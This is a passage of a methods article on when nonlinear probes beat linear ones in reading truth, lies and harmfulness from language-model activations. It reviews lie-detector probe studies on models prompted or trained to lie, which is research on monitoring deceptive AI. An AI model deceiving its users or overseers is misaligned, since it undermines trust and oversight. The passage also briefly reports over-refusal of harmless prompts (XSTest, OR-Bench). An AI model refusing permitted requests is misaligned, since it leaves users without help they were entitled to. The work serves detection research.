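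This calculation favors the probe because it assumes that the code lies along two coordinates, when a real code could lie along any pair of directions. An MLP doesn't use an explicit list of products, but it has a similar problem, since many curved boundaries fit a small training set and few of them match the code.

The training procedure can also cause a nonlinear probe to miss a signal. Researchers often use early stopping, which ends training when the validation loss stops improving. If the MLP first learns strong linear cues and then makes slow progress on a weak nonlinear one, training may end before that progress shows in the loss. Starting the nonlinear probe from the fitted linear one, as Oldfield and colleagues did, at least keeps it from losing the linear signal.

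Preprocessing can also keep a probe from finding a nonlinear code. Lee and colleagues reduced the activations of instruction-tuned models to the 64 directions of greatest variance, which would have removed any nonlinear code in the other directions before training. With this reduction, their MLP's average AUROC fell from 0.950 to 0.938.

*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* measured how much extra flexibility can hurt a probe's performance on a small dataset. The researchers trained probes to tell which of two demographic groups, such as men or women, a sentence referred to. They used 300 sentences per setting and five-fold cross-validation, so each probe had about 240 training examples. The 72 settings were all the combinations of six language models, four attributes and three percentages of sentences that mentioned a group (10%, 30% and 100%).

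| Probe | Median change in AUROC from linear | Settings with a gain above 0.005 | Settings where it detected a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | – | – | 69 |
| MLP with one hidden layer | −0.015 | 4 | 53 |
| Kernel classifier (curved boundary) | −0.068 | 0 | 46 |

The MLP missed the signal in many settings where logistic regression found it. The study explains this with a model in which the two groups form clouds of the same shape. A flat boundary is optimal there, so a nonlinear probe's extra flexibility lowers its accuracy without any benefit. Real activations may differ from this model, in which case the probe could have regained some of that accuracy by using nonlinear structure. A tie on 300 examples could therefore hide a small nonlinear signal. In a third of the settings, where every sentence mentioned a group, the linear probes were also at or near the ceiling.

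### Learning curves and description length

A learning curve shows a probe's score at increasing training-set sizes. If the two probes tie on the full training set, but the linear probe's curve has flattened while the MLP's is still rising, the MLP may score higher with more data. If both curves have stayed flat over the last few doublings of the training set, more data of the same kind probably won't separate their scores.

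Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turned the learning curve into a single number. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels. She sends them to Bob in blocks. The first block costs log₂K bits per label, where K is the number of classes. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂p bits. The total is the online codelength:

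L = t₁·log₂K − Σ log₂ p(label), summed over all labels after the first t₁

A probe that learns quickly has a short code because it predicts the early blocks well. The table gives an invented example with 1,600 yes/no labels. The middle columns show the geometric mean of the probabilities that each probe assigns to the correct labels in the next block.

| Labels already sent | Next block | Linear | MLP | Linear, bits | MLP, bits |
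|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 32 | 74 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 37 | 83 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 48 | 74 |
| 800 | 800 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 84 | 84 |
| Total | 1,600 | | | 301 | 414 |

Both probes end at the same probability, but the linear probe's code is 113 bits shorter, so a linear rule is easier to learn from these activations. The last doubling of the training labels raised the MLP's probability from 0.88 to 0.93 and the linear probe's only from 0.92 to 0.93, so the MLP might well overtake the linear probe with another 1,600 labels. Researchers should therefore report the learning curve as well as the total code length, because the total favours the probe that learns faster even if the slower one ends up better.

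Voita and Titov used codelength to compare tasks and layers, with one type of MLP throughout. On the lowest layer of ELMo, an early language model, the MLP identified parts of speech with 93.7% accuracy. It reached 96.3% on an artificial task in which every word had a random tag. Judged by accuracy, the layer seems to encode the random tags better, but their codelength was longer (302 kilobits, against 173 for the real tags) because the MLP had to learn them word by word. When Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe settings, codelength was much more stable than accuracy.

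### When the MLP learns the task itself

The random tags come from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). Hewitt and Liang point out that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve all the information in the input. High accuracy may then reflect what the probe learned more than what the model learned.

Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary one random tag, which it keeps in every sentence. A probe can predict these tags only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. These are their results for parts of speech:

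| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP memorised far more than the linear probe but gained only 0.1 points on the real task. Cutting it to ten hidden units barely reduced its accuracy on that task. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, didn't reliably reduce memorisation, but a suitable penalty on large weights did.

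On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, an MLP scored 92.3% and the simplest probe 89.0%. The MLP led by 10.6 points on the random version of the task, so its 3.3-point lead on the real task may come from memorising words rather than from a nonlinear code. The control can't confirm this, because an MLP that can memorise may still have learned something else.

The random tags also help interpret ties. The linear probe memorised many of these tags, but the MLP was 21.6 points more accurate on them, so a generally poor training set-up didn't cause its tie with the linear probe on parts of speech. However, the MLP had about 950,000 training words, far more than most truth or harm datasets offer.

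*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the random tags in a control task make it trivial and unlike natural language, since the best model for it only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the language model had random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on how easily a probe can identify words from the activations, as well as on the probe's capacity.

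For datasets with one label per statement, researchers have to choose carefully what to randomise. Lee and colleagues shuffled the labels and got an AUROC of 0.500. If labels are shuffled item by item, nothing in the training set can predict a test label, so even a probe that memorises the whole training set will score at chance. A control closer to Hewitt and Liang's would assign random labels to something that recurs in both the training and test sets, such as cities or question templates.

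*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses controls of this kind. Its probes predict success from a model's hidden states. The success rate varies with a state's position, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 probes in the main comparison beat the second control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen.

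### Selectivity as a test of linearity

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, used selectivity to compare the two probes directly:

gap = selectivity of the MLP − selectivity of the linear probe

Li and Subramani tested 25 language models in six languages. One task was to identify a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and the other was to identify its dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked". The gap was negative on average for both tasks, even though the MLP was usually more accurate at finding dictionary forms. They conclude that the MLP's extra capacity captures spurious correlations.

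That conclusion doesn't follow from the sign of the gap. Rearranging the formula gives:

gap = (MLP's lead on real labels) − (MLP's lead on random labels)

Suppose the MLP leads by 10 points on real labels and by 20 on random ones. Subtracting the second lead from the first gives a gap of −10, but all 10 points of the lead on real labels could come from a nonlinear code. Ceilings make the measure worse. If the linear probe is nearly perfect on real labels, the MLP has almost no room to lead there, so even a modest advantage in memorising random labels makes the gap negative. Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech results would give a gap of −21.5. Reporting the two leads separately is more informative.

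Dictionary forms are also a difficult case for this control. Finding "walk" from "walked" mostly means recognising the word and recalling its entry, which is also how a probe solves the random version. The near-zero selectivity of both probes is therefore unsurprising.

### Random labels that score as high as real ones

A control can prevent a serious mistake when a few labels cover most of the data. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied function vectors, which are directions that make a model perform a task, such as naming an object's colour, when added to its activations. In 10 of 72 combinations of model and task, the vector worked but the model's output layer could not decode the right answer from any earlier layer. Nadaf trained MLPs with 1,024 hidden units to test whether the answer was present in another form.

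The MLP's top ten guesses included the correct object colour in 82% to 88% of cases. An MLP trained on shuffled labels scored 88% to 99%. There are few common colours, so a probe can do well by always listing the most frequent ones. Without this control, Nadaf would have wrongly counted the colour as readable in all six models.

The control supported other results. In one version of Gemma, the output layer identified a word's first letter in 8% of cases, the MLP in 91%, and the shuffled-label MLP in 35%. The MLP recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 puzzling combinations. Nadaf interprets these five as nonlinear encodings, but the comparison did not include an ordinary linear probe. The output layer has fixed weights, and the corrected version Nadaf tried could only rescale and shift each coordinate. A trained linear probe might have recovered the same answers.

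The other five combinations are weak evidence that the answer was missing. Each task had only 60 to 95 distinct inputs, and 80% of them went into training. An MLP trained on about 70 words could easily miss a real code.

### Giving the baseline the same probe

If researchers use an MLP on the activations but a linear classifier for their word-only baseline, they change both the probe and its input. Garg and Shani (2026) avoided this in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, which studied how models that combine images and text encode spatial relations in captions. They trained a probe to identify the relation in original captions such as "A cup is on a table" and tested it on edited ones such as "A cup is beneath a table". The score is the share of edited captions for which the probe gives the new relation, minus the share expected by chance.

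On the spatial task, an MLP scored 0.214 from the second layer of the model CLIP and 0.218 from word counts, so the two inputs gave almost equal scores with the same probe. Logistic regression scored 0.359 from word counts alone. Comparing that score with the MLP's 0.214 makes the activations seem to carry much less information than the words, but almost all of the gap comes from using different probes.

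The second comparison is fairer, but it also reveals a training problem. An MLP can copy a linear classifier, yet this one scored 0.141 lower than logistic regression on the same word counts. It had to learn 16 relations from roughly 1,200 captions, and Garg and Shani used early stopping. If it performed this badly on word counts, it may have performed badly on the activations too. Running both probes on both inputs is an easy way to find such failures.

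### Removing the linear signal first

When a linear probe scores close to the ceiling, researchers can make room for improvement by removing the linear signal and training an MLP on what remains. *LEACE* (2023) proves that if all classes have the same average activation, the removal is complete, meaning no linear predictor can achieve a lower loss than one that doesn't use the activations. This holds for the log loss and any other loss that is convex in the predictor's output.

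If all classes have the same average activation, a linear predictor cannot achieve a lower convex loss than a constant prediction. By Jensen's inequality, the predictor's average loss over each class is at least its loss at the class's average activation. Because the classes share that average, the predictor gives the same output there for every class, so its total loss is at least that of always predicting that output.

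Marks and Tegmark explain that, with two classes, removing a single direction can achieve this only if that direction is the difference between the class averages. Logistic regression then has nothing to learn, but an MLP's AUROC could in principle be anywhere up to 1.

The theorem is about loss, so it doesn't rule out every useful flat boundary. Suppose all true statements lie at 0 along some axis, while two thirds of false ones lie at +1 and one third at −2. Both classes average 0, so logistic regression learns nothing, but a cut at 0.5 would classify 83% of a balanced dataset correctly. An MLP's success after the removal might therefore come from a flat boundary that logistic regression cannot find.

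### What removing the mean difference tested

The theorem explains why detection fell to chance (AUROC dropped from 0.928 to 0.499) when Lee and colleagues removed the difference between the class averages. The drop follows largely from algebra and would have happened even with a magnitude or XOR code left intact, though they present it as evidence that the signal is essentially a mean shift.

The removed direction scored only 0.834 on its own, so the other directions evidently helped the full probe reach 0.928. They can help without carrying any class information themselves, which could explain the fall. Suppose one coordinate contains signal plus noise and another contains the same noise alone. Subtracting the second from the first leaves a clean signal, but a linear probe can't use the second once the first is removed.

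Other results in the study are more direct evidence about nonlinear structure. The MLP tied with logistic regression on the intact activations, and the variances along the 20 largest components were highly correlated between the two classes on TruthfulQA (0.96 to 0.98). This correlation is evidence against some differences in shape between the classes. But it isn't affected by differences in overall scale, and it doesn't compare the directions in which the two classes vary.

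An MLP trained on the activations after the removal would be a better test. If it stayed at chance despite ample data, a strong nonlinear code would be unlikely. If it succeeded, the activations would contain some nonlinear information about the label, though this might only duplicate the linear signal. Finding out whether it adds anything still requires the comparison on intact activations.

### Unequal spread and other explanations for a gain

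An MLP can succeed after the removal only because one class varies more than the other. If two classes have the same mean along an axis but one has twice the standard deviation, distance from the mean separates them with an AUROC of 0.70. Much smaller differences add up over many dimensions. If one class has a 10% larger standard deviation in each of 100 independent directions, the total squared distance from the mean gives an AUROC of about 0.83.

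Harmful prompts collected from many sources could easily be more varied than harmless prompts from one source. The MLP's gain would then reflect how researchers built the dataset. To check this, they can score each activation by its distance from the common average. If this score classifies prompts as well as the MLP, unequal spread can explain the result. A magnitude code is also a difference in spread, but along one particular axis, so the next step is to test whether the difference is concentrated along that axis or scattered over many directions.

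If a nonlinear probe fails to find the concept after the removal, that result should also be checked with other types of probe, because one type may miss what another finds. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested three types on activations after an attempt to remove a concept completely. On one dataset, where guessing the more common class gave 50.1% accuracy, an MLP reached 52.9%, a kernel classifier 56.0% and a nearest-neighbour classifier 57.3%. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) found that protection against one kind of nonlinear classifier didn't carry over to others.

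If researchers suspect a particular interaction, they can also fit a separate linear probe to each subgroup. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) did this for each class of a second label. Linear probes could sometimes read a concept within these classes that they could barely read from the whole dataset. For truth and negation, this would mean one probe for affirmative statements and one for negated ones. Each probe only has to learn a linear rule, so it may need far fewer examples than an MLP.

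### Planting a known signal

The most direct way to find out what an MLP would have detected is to add a nonlinear signal to the real activations and repeat the experiment. The following procedure adds an XOR signal.

1. Pick two random perpendicular directions, u and v, and measure how much the activations vary along each.
2. For every item, draw a random value b of +1 or −1. Set a = b if the item's label is positive and a = −b if it is negative.
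3. Add k·a standard deviations along u and k·b standard deviations along v. The number k is the strength of the signal.
4. Train both probes on the altered activations, with the same settings, data split and tuning as in the real comparison.
5. Repeat this for several strengths, training-set sizes, pairs of directions and random seeds.
6. Report the weakest signal for which the MLP beat the linear probe, by a paired test, in at least 80% of runs.

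In a balanced dataset, neither a nor b alone predicts the label, so the planted signal doesn't help the linear probe. To plant a magnitude signal, researchers can move each item along one direction with a random sign, by k if the item is benign and by 3k if it is harmful.

Strengths are easier to interpret as the accuracy of an ideal probe that knows u and v and uses nothing else. If the existing variation follows independent normal distributions, this probe gets each sign right with probability Φ(k). It gets the label right when both signs are right or both are wrong, so its accuracy is Φ(k)² + (1 − Φ(k))².

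| Strength k | Ideal accuracy | Correlation of the right product with the label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 96% | 0.80 |

In the earlier calculation, chance correlations reached 0.31 with 300 examples. The weakest signal in the last column would be lost among them, even if it lay along two coordinates.

It helps to plant the nonlinear signal twice, once in the intact activations and once after removing the linear signal. The first test covers the whole comparison, including the ceiling. If the linear probe already scores 0.998, even a strong planted signal will hardly change the result, which shows that the dataset could not have revealed a natural nonlinear code either. The second tests only whether the MLP can learn the planted signal. If the MLP succeeds only in the second test, the ceiling is the problem, and if it fails both, it probably needs more data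 or better tuning.

Runs with k = 0 show how often the procedure reports a signal that isn't there, if the labels are also random. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* ran its linear detection test on pure noise. Treating five reshuffles of the same data as independent produced false alarms in 22% to 37% of runs, against a target of 5%. A stricter threshold lowered the false alarm rate to between 1.7% and 4.1% in all valid settings.

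The same study measured how often linear probes detected signals of known strength at different sample sizes. On synthetic data, the probes needed a share of informative sentences about 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical minimum. Measuring the same for MLPs on planted XORs would show how far a real probe falls short of the ideal one.

A planted control tests only whether the probe can find the kind of signal that researchers planted. A natural code might follow a curve, involve five features or lie in directions where the activations vary a lot. If the MLP finds a planted XOR at k = 1, it probably didn't miss a similar natural code of that strength, but this is little evidence that it would have found a more complicated one.

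### The nonlinear gap in Othello-GPT

In one well-known case, an MLP probe decisively beat a linear probe, but researchers later found a linear code in the same model. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. They then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white.

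The linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares at every layer, while the best MLP misclassified only 1.7%. On a copy of the network with random weights, the MLP's error rate was above 25%, barely better than the linear probe's, so the MLP was unlikely to be working out the board from the moves itself. Changing the activations until the MLP decoded a different board also changed the model's moves to suit that board. Li and colleagues concluded that the model had a nonlinear representation of the board.

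*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same model but replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move.

| Probe and labels | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| MLP: black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

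A black disc is "mine" on black's turn and "yours" on white's turn. A disc's colour therefore depends on both whether it is "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it is, much like an XOR. The MLP could combine the two, but the linear probe would have needed opposite weights on alternate turns.

Nanda and colleagues also changed the model's predicted moves by adding the linear directions to its activations. To flip a disc, for example, they pushed the activation towards "mine". The predictions then averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the earlier nonlinear method and 2.72 without intervention. This is strong evidence that the model uses the linear code.

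The MLP's original advantage was real, and Nanda and colleagues say their results don't contradict the earlier ones. Colour was a nonlinear function of the activations, but the model represented pieces by whether they belonged to the player about to move. An MLP can therefore outperform a linear probe because the researchers' label combines several linear features. If Li and colleagues had probed only positions where black was about to move, "black" and "mine" would have been the same label, and the linear probe would probably have matched the MLP.

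## How to build datasets that leave room for a difference

Dataset makers can build in the kind of variety that separated the two probes in the Othello study. They can include middle cases, vary other properties of the text independently of the label, make small edits that change the label, or look for items that a simpler classifier gets wrong. Each design can also produce misleading results.

The argument for harder tests predates most probes for truth and harm. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) found that linear probes were almost as good as MLPs at two popular tasks, naming a word's part of speech and the grammatical relation between two words. They concluded that the tasks were too easy. Looking up each English word in a dictionary made from the training labels gave 86% accuracy on parts of speech, and word vectors that ignore the rest of the sentence often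 beat activations from BERT.

Pimentel and colleagues then had probes reconstruct the full grammatical structure of a sentence. Extra capacity had barely improved accuracy on the two easy tasks, but the more complex probes were more accurate on this one. Some of that advantage may come from learning grammar from the training labels, so a harder task still needs controls for memorisation.

### Graded sets

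A graded dataset, which has several levels of severity or certainty instead of yes/no labels, can reveal whether a model encodes those levels out of order or unevenly spaced. Researchers can detect uneven spacing by training both the linear and nonlinear probes to predict the grade itself. They can detect levels that are out of order by training yes/no probes and reporting the accuracy at each level. If a linear probe fails on one middle level but succeeds on the levels on either side, the model may encode that level out of order.

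In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) included statements that are neither true nor false. They trained a linear probe to separate true statements from all the others and measured how its boundary shifted when they changed the definition of truth. With this third class, an MLP could outperform a linear probe if true statements lay between the other two classes along some axis, because isolating them would take two cuts and a linear probe can make only one.

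The harm datasets described so far mostly have yes/no labels. SNLI and MNLI, two datasets about whether one sentence follows from another, come closer to a graded design because five people labelled each validation item. The makers kept an item if at least three of the five agreed. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) suggests collecting more labels for disputed items and scoring models on how well they predict the whole spread of answers. Researchers could do the same for harm.

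Raters should grade severity on a scale, and researchers should keep every rating so that they can tell a split vote from a middle grade. If five raters all choose "mildly harmful", they agree about a middle case, but if three choose "harmless" and two choose "severe", the prompt is probably ambiguous.

Middle cases also lower the best attainable score. If 70% of all potential raters would call a prompt harmful, a majority of five randomly chosen raters would call it harmful only 84% of the time. A probe that always gave the majority view of all potential raters would therefore score 84% on such prompts. With 15 raters, it would score 95%. If a third of the dataset were like this and the rest were clear, the ceiling would be about 95% with five raters and 98% with 15.

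### Crossed sets

In a crossed dataset, the label varies independently of other properties, such as negation, topic, tone or the instructions given to the model. With two binary properties, the dataset has four combinations, ideally in equal numbers. This design can expose interactions such as XOR, and labels encoded along a direction that changes with the context.

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler used true and false statements in both affirmative and negated form. They found two directions in the activations of several language models. True statements lie further along the first direction than false ones, with or without negation. Along the second, negation reverses the order of true and false statements. A linear probe can use the first direction and ignore the second, so the dataset revealed an interaction between truth and negation without giving a nonlinear probe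 an advantage. A tie between linear and nonlinear probes on this dataset would support a broader conclusion than a tie on affirmative statements alone, because the same linear readout would have to work for affirmative and negated statements.

A crossed set can also separate one linear method from another. The online summary of *Truth is Universal* reports that, on lies a model told in realistic scenarios, logistic regression reached 79% accuracy and a linear method that learns the two directions separately reached 95%. The conference abstract gives 82% for the two-direction method, so the size of its lead is uncertain. Even so, if an MLP beats logistic regression on new kinds of data, a better linear probe might match it.

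Context is another property to cross with truth. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) tests probes on statements that follow affirmed or negated premises. The probes' outputs depended on the premises, as they should, but also on irrelevant information.

### Crossing truth with role-play and obedience

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 responses from three language models. The models answered factual questions truthfully as ordinary assistants and falsely as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In this form, a probe can score perfectly by recognising the system prompt that sets up the character. The researchers therefore made a second version, in which they placed both the true and the false answer after the same character prompt.

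They also built three sets in which truth always goes against something that often accompanies it:

- **Likelihood:** earlier examples in the prompt make the false answer more probable.
- **Character's belief:** the model plays someone who privately believes the false answer.
- **Obedience:** only the false answer follows a formatting instruction. When the model has to answer in square brackets, for instance, the choices for 7 + 6 are "(13)" and "[11]".

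The table gives AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B for four of the probes, named here by their training data.

| Training data | Own prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts, with negations | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Paired true and false replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
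| Facts, negations and forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The last probe is von Klinski and colleagues' own. Its training data includes questions where the system prompt calls for a wrong answer, so following instructions doesn't always mean answering truthfully.

All the probes in the study are linear, including the one that scored almost perfectly with better training data, so the low scores in the first three rows don't indicate a nonlinear code. The near-perfect score also creates a new ceiling, because an MLP trained on the same data could gain at most 0.024 with the shared character prompt and nothing on the other three sets.

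Each of the three special sets opposes truth to one other property instead of crossing the two. A probe that detected only disobedience would therefore score 1.000 on the obedience set. Adding items where the true answer also follows the instruction would lower that probe's score.

Researchers can also cross truth with the type of lie, because Liars' Bench found that detectors often fail to transfer from one type to another. Discussing this result, Anthropic suggests that training detectors on lies the model did not write may teach them the wrong features.

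Labelling a model's statement as a lie requires evidence about what the model believes. Cooney, Africa and Irving found in *Did you lie?* that many existing models trained to lie don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. They made 13 new models and used the models' written reasoning to check their hidden beliefs. For the role-play data, von Klinski and colleagues asked the model each question five times without assigning it a character, and discarded the question if the answers didn't match the facts.

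### Rewording statements away from familiar text

Most crossed sets vary properties the researchers thought of in advance. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) instead made statements less like a model's training text in general. It added typos and stray punctuation, negated the statements, translated them into French and Spanish, and reordered their words in the style of Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"). It then trained and tested new probes on each altered version, so the results don't simply measure how well probes trained on the original statements transfer.

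The study tested a linear probe and an MLP with three hidden layers. On the original True-False statements, both had an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama-3.1-8B. Scores fell as the text became less likely under the model. The table shows the slope of that decline on True-False, with standard errors, where a more negative slope means a faster decline.

| Language model | Linear probe | MLP |
|---|---|---|
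| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.46 ± 0.08 | −0.43 ± 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −0.98 ± 0.26 | −1.53 ± 0.34 |
| OLMo-2-7B | −0.69 ± 0.11 | −0.68 ± 0.15 |
| OLMo-7B (base) | −0.79 ± 0.14 | −1.45 ± 0.18 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.00 ± 0.00 | −0.07 ± 0.07 |

The paper's main text swaps the two Llama-3.1-8B slopes, but they are too close for this to matter. The MLP did not clearly decline more slowly than the linear probe in any of these models, and in OLMo-7B it declined much faster. If the rewording had weakened a linear signal and left a nonlinear one intact, the MLP should have declined more slowly.

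A slope doesn't show which probe scored higher, though. An MLP could score higher on every version and still decline at the same rate as a linear probe, and the paper gives most of the scores only in charts. Some of the probes may also have trained badly. For the two Gemma models, seven of the linear probe's eight slopes across four datasets are 0.00 with a standard error of 0.00. A score that stays the same however much the text changes suggests that the probe learned nothing.

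Negating every statement had no effect on either probe's AUROC with Llama-3.1-8B. This doesn't test for the XOR of truth and negation described earlier, because the negated version contained no original statements. Pooling the original and negated statements would have made a better test.

Automatic rewording can also make labels wrong. A typo in an atomic number can make a true statement false, and a translation program can change a statement's meaning. The usable headroom is then smaller than it appears from the lower scores. Researchers should have people check a sample of each altered version and report the gap between the probes for each version.

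### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two texts that differ by a few words but have opposite labels. Both texts have the same topic, length and tone, so a probe can't use these to tell them apart. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk et al., 2023) contains 25 harmless prompts of each of ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech and violent acts in video games, as well as harmful counterparts made with small edits. Llama 2's chat model fully refused 24 of the 25 harmless prompts that put an alarming act in a safe context, so such prompts are good candidates for a hard test set.

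A single pair may still differ by a telltale word. "Person" is more common in harmful requests to kill something than "Python process" is, and a word-only classifier can learn this. Sets of four prompts solve the problem:

| | Water | Antifreeze |
|---|---|---|
| "How do I get my dog to drink …?" | harmless | harmful |
| "How do I stop my dog from drinking …?" | harmful | harmless |

Every word now appears equally often in both classes. A classifier that adds up a score for each word has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 within such a set, whatever scores it uses. If switching the verb phrase changes the total by *a* and switching the drink changes it by *b*, the four comparisons between a harmful and a harmless prompt have differences of *a*, *b*, −*a* and −*b*, so the harmful prompt scores higher as often as it scores lower.

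Within such a set, the label is the XOR of the verb phrase and the drink. As in the truth and negation example, a linear probe can classify all four prompts correctly only if the model has already combined the two features, whereas an MLP could combine them itself.

Minimal pairs can mislead if researchers split a pair between the training and test sets, as may have happened in PoolBench, because this penalises probes that memorise. All versions of a scenario should therefore go in the same set. Researchers should also check that the edits don't leave traces, for example by always making the text slightly longer.

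### Adversarial sets and the selection trap

Another way to make a dataset harder is to keep only the items that some classifier gets wrong. This can bias the comparison if that classifier is one of the probes being compared.

Suppose a linear probe and an MLP are both wrong on 10% of 10,000 items, and their errors are independent:

| | MLP right | MLP wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Linear right | 8,100 | 900 |
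| Linear wrong | 900 | 100 |

If researchers keep only the linear probe's 1,000 errors, the linear probe scores 0% on the new dataset and the MLP scores 90%, even though the probes are equally good. Selecting the MLP's errors instead would reverse the result. Real probes tend to make some of the same errors, which would shrink the false gap but not remove it.

Keeping every item that at least one probe gets wrong is fairer, but it adds no information. In a hypothetical case where the MLP is wrong on only 8% of the items, the accuracy gap is 2 percentage points on the full dataset and almost 12 points on the selected items. The discordant items are the same in both cases, so McNemar's test gives the same result.

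### AFLite

*AFLite*, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, is an automatic way of removing easy items. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced it for a dataset of commonsense puzzles. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a language model on a small part of the data, set that part aside, and compute activations for the rest.
2. Train many linear classifiers on random subsets, and have each one predict the labels of items it did not train on.
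3. Give each item a predictability score, the share of these predictions that are correct.
4. Remove the items with the highest scores, as long as they are above a threshold such as 0.75.
5. Repeat until few items exceed the threshold or the dataset reaches its minimum size.

In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) tested AFLite on an artificial dataset whose two classes formed concentric circles, which a flat boundary cannot separate. To imitate superficial cues, they added coordinates that gave away the class of 75% of the points. With the most widely separated circles, logistic regression reached 83.5% accuracy and a classifier with a curved boundary reached 97.0%. AFLite removed most of the points with cues, which lowered the scores to 50.7% and 90.7% and widened the gap from 13.5 to 40 percentage points.

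That experiment is encouraging because the true pattern was known. Nobody knows the true pattern in real activations, and a linear filter applied to the same activations as the probes would remove exactly the examples a linear probe gets right, so it could create a nonlinear advantage where none existed.

Phang and colleagues found a similar bias when they filtered test sets with 18 language models. Filtering lowered all the models' scores, but a model built on the same pretrained network as the filter usually fell several places in the ranking. The filter and the tested model were trained in separate runs, so training a new linear probe for the comparison would not avoid the problem. The strongest filters also made the test sets too hard for models to score far above chance. On MNLI, where guessing gives about 33%, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none exceeded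 45% after the strongest filter.

The filtered sets also contained more items that the human labellers had disagreed about. Similarly, Le Bras and colleagues found that filtering SNLI lowered human accuracy from 88.1% to 77.8%. Wrong labels are probably part of the cause. Suppose 2% of 10,000 labels are wrong and a classifier identifies the true class 90% of the time. It disagrees with the label on 980 correctly labelled items and 180 mislabelled ones. Keeping only these items raises the share of wrong labels from 2% to about 16%.

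### Selecting hard items safely

A safer filter is a word-only classifier, because it does not use the activations and is not one of the probes being compared. Researchers should train it on separate items so that it doesn't memorise the ones it will filter. The selected items will still put whichever probe relies more on words at a disadvantage. The resulting difference between the probes is real, but it is not by itself evidence of a nonlinear code.

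Researchers can also use a probe's errors to find difficult kinds of text and then write new items of those kinds. For example, if a linear probe often wrongly flags questions about video games as harmful, they could collect 200 new questions about games and test both probes on all of them, including the easy ones. This would compare the probes fairly on questions about games, but it would not measure the gap between them on harm detection in general.

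Finally, people should recheck the labels of the selected items without seeing the original labels or the probes' answers. *OR-Bench*, the source of alarming but harmless prompts in an earlier comparison, shows why. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite toxic prompts into harmless ones and kept the rewrites that at least two of three other models judged safe. In a check against expert labels, this vote passed 16% of toxic prompts as safe. Because few of the rewritten prompts were toxic before the vote, Cui and colleagues estimate that only about 1.8% of those that passed are toxic.

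They then made a hard subset of about 1,000 prompts that several leading models refused to answer. Models are more likely to refuse a toxic prompt than a harmless one, so this subset probably has a higher share of labeling mistakes. If models were ten times as likely to refuse toxic prompts, the share of toxic prompts would rise from 1.8% to about 16%. Some of a probe's apparent false alarms on these prompts may therefore be correct.

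### A worked design for harm

The following plan combines these ideas. Its basic unit is a scenario, such as the dog and the two drinks. Writers choose 400 scenarios, 40 from each of ten topics, and write 16 versions of each by combining four properties:

| Property | Two values | Reason for varying it |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | bring something about, prevent it | makes harm depend on an interaction |
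| Object | dangerous, beneficial | completes the interaction |
| Form | question, command | could expose a magnitude code whose sign depends on the form |
| Wording | with an alarming word, without one | stops alarming words from predicting the label |

A request is harmful if it aims to cause contact with something dangerous or to prevent access to something beneficial. Half of the 16 versions are therefore harmful, and the classes are balanced within every topic, form and style of wording. Alarming words have to sound natural in harmless requests too, as in "How do I get my dog to drink water in this killer heat?" The scenarios should range from minor to severe harm so that the data include middle cases.

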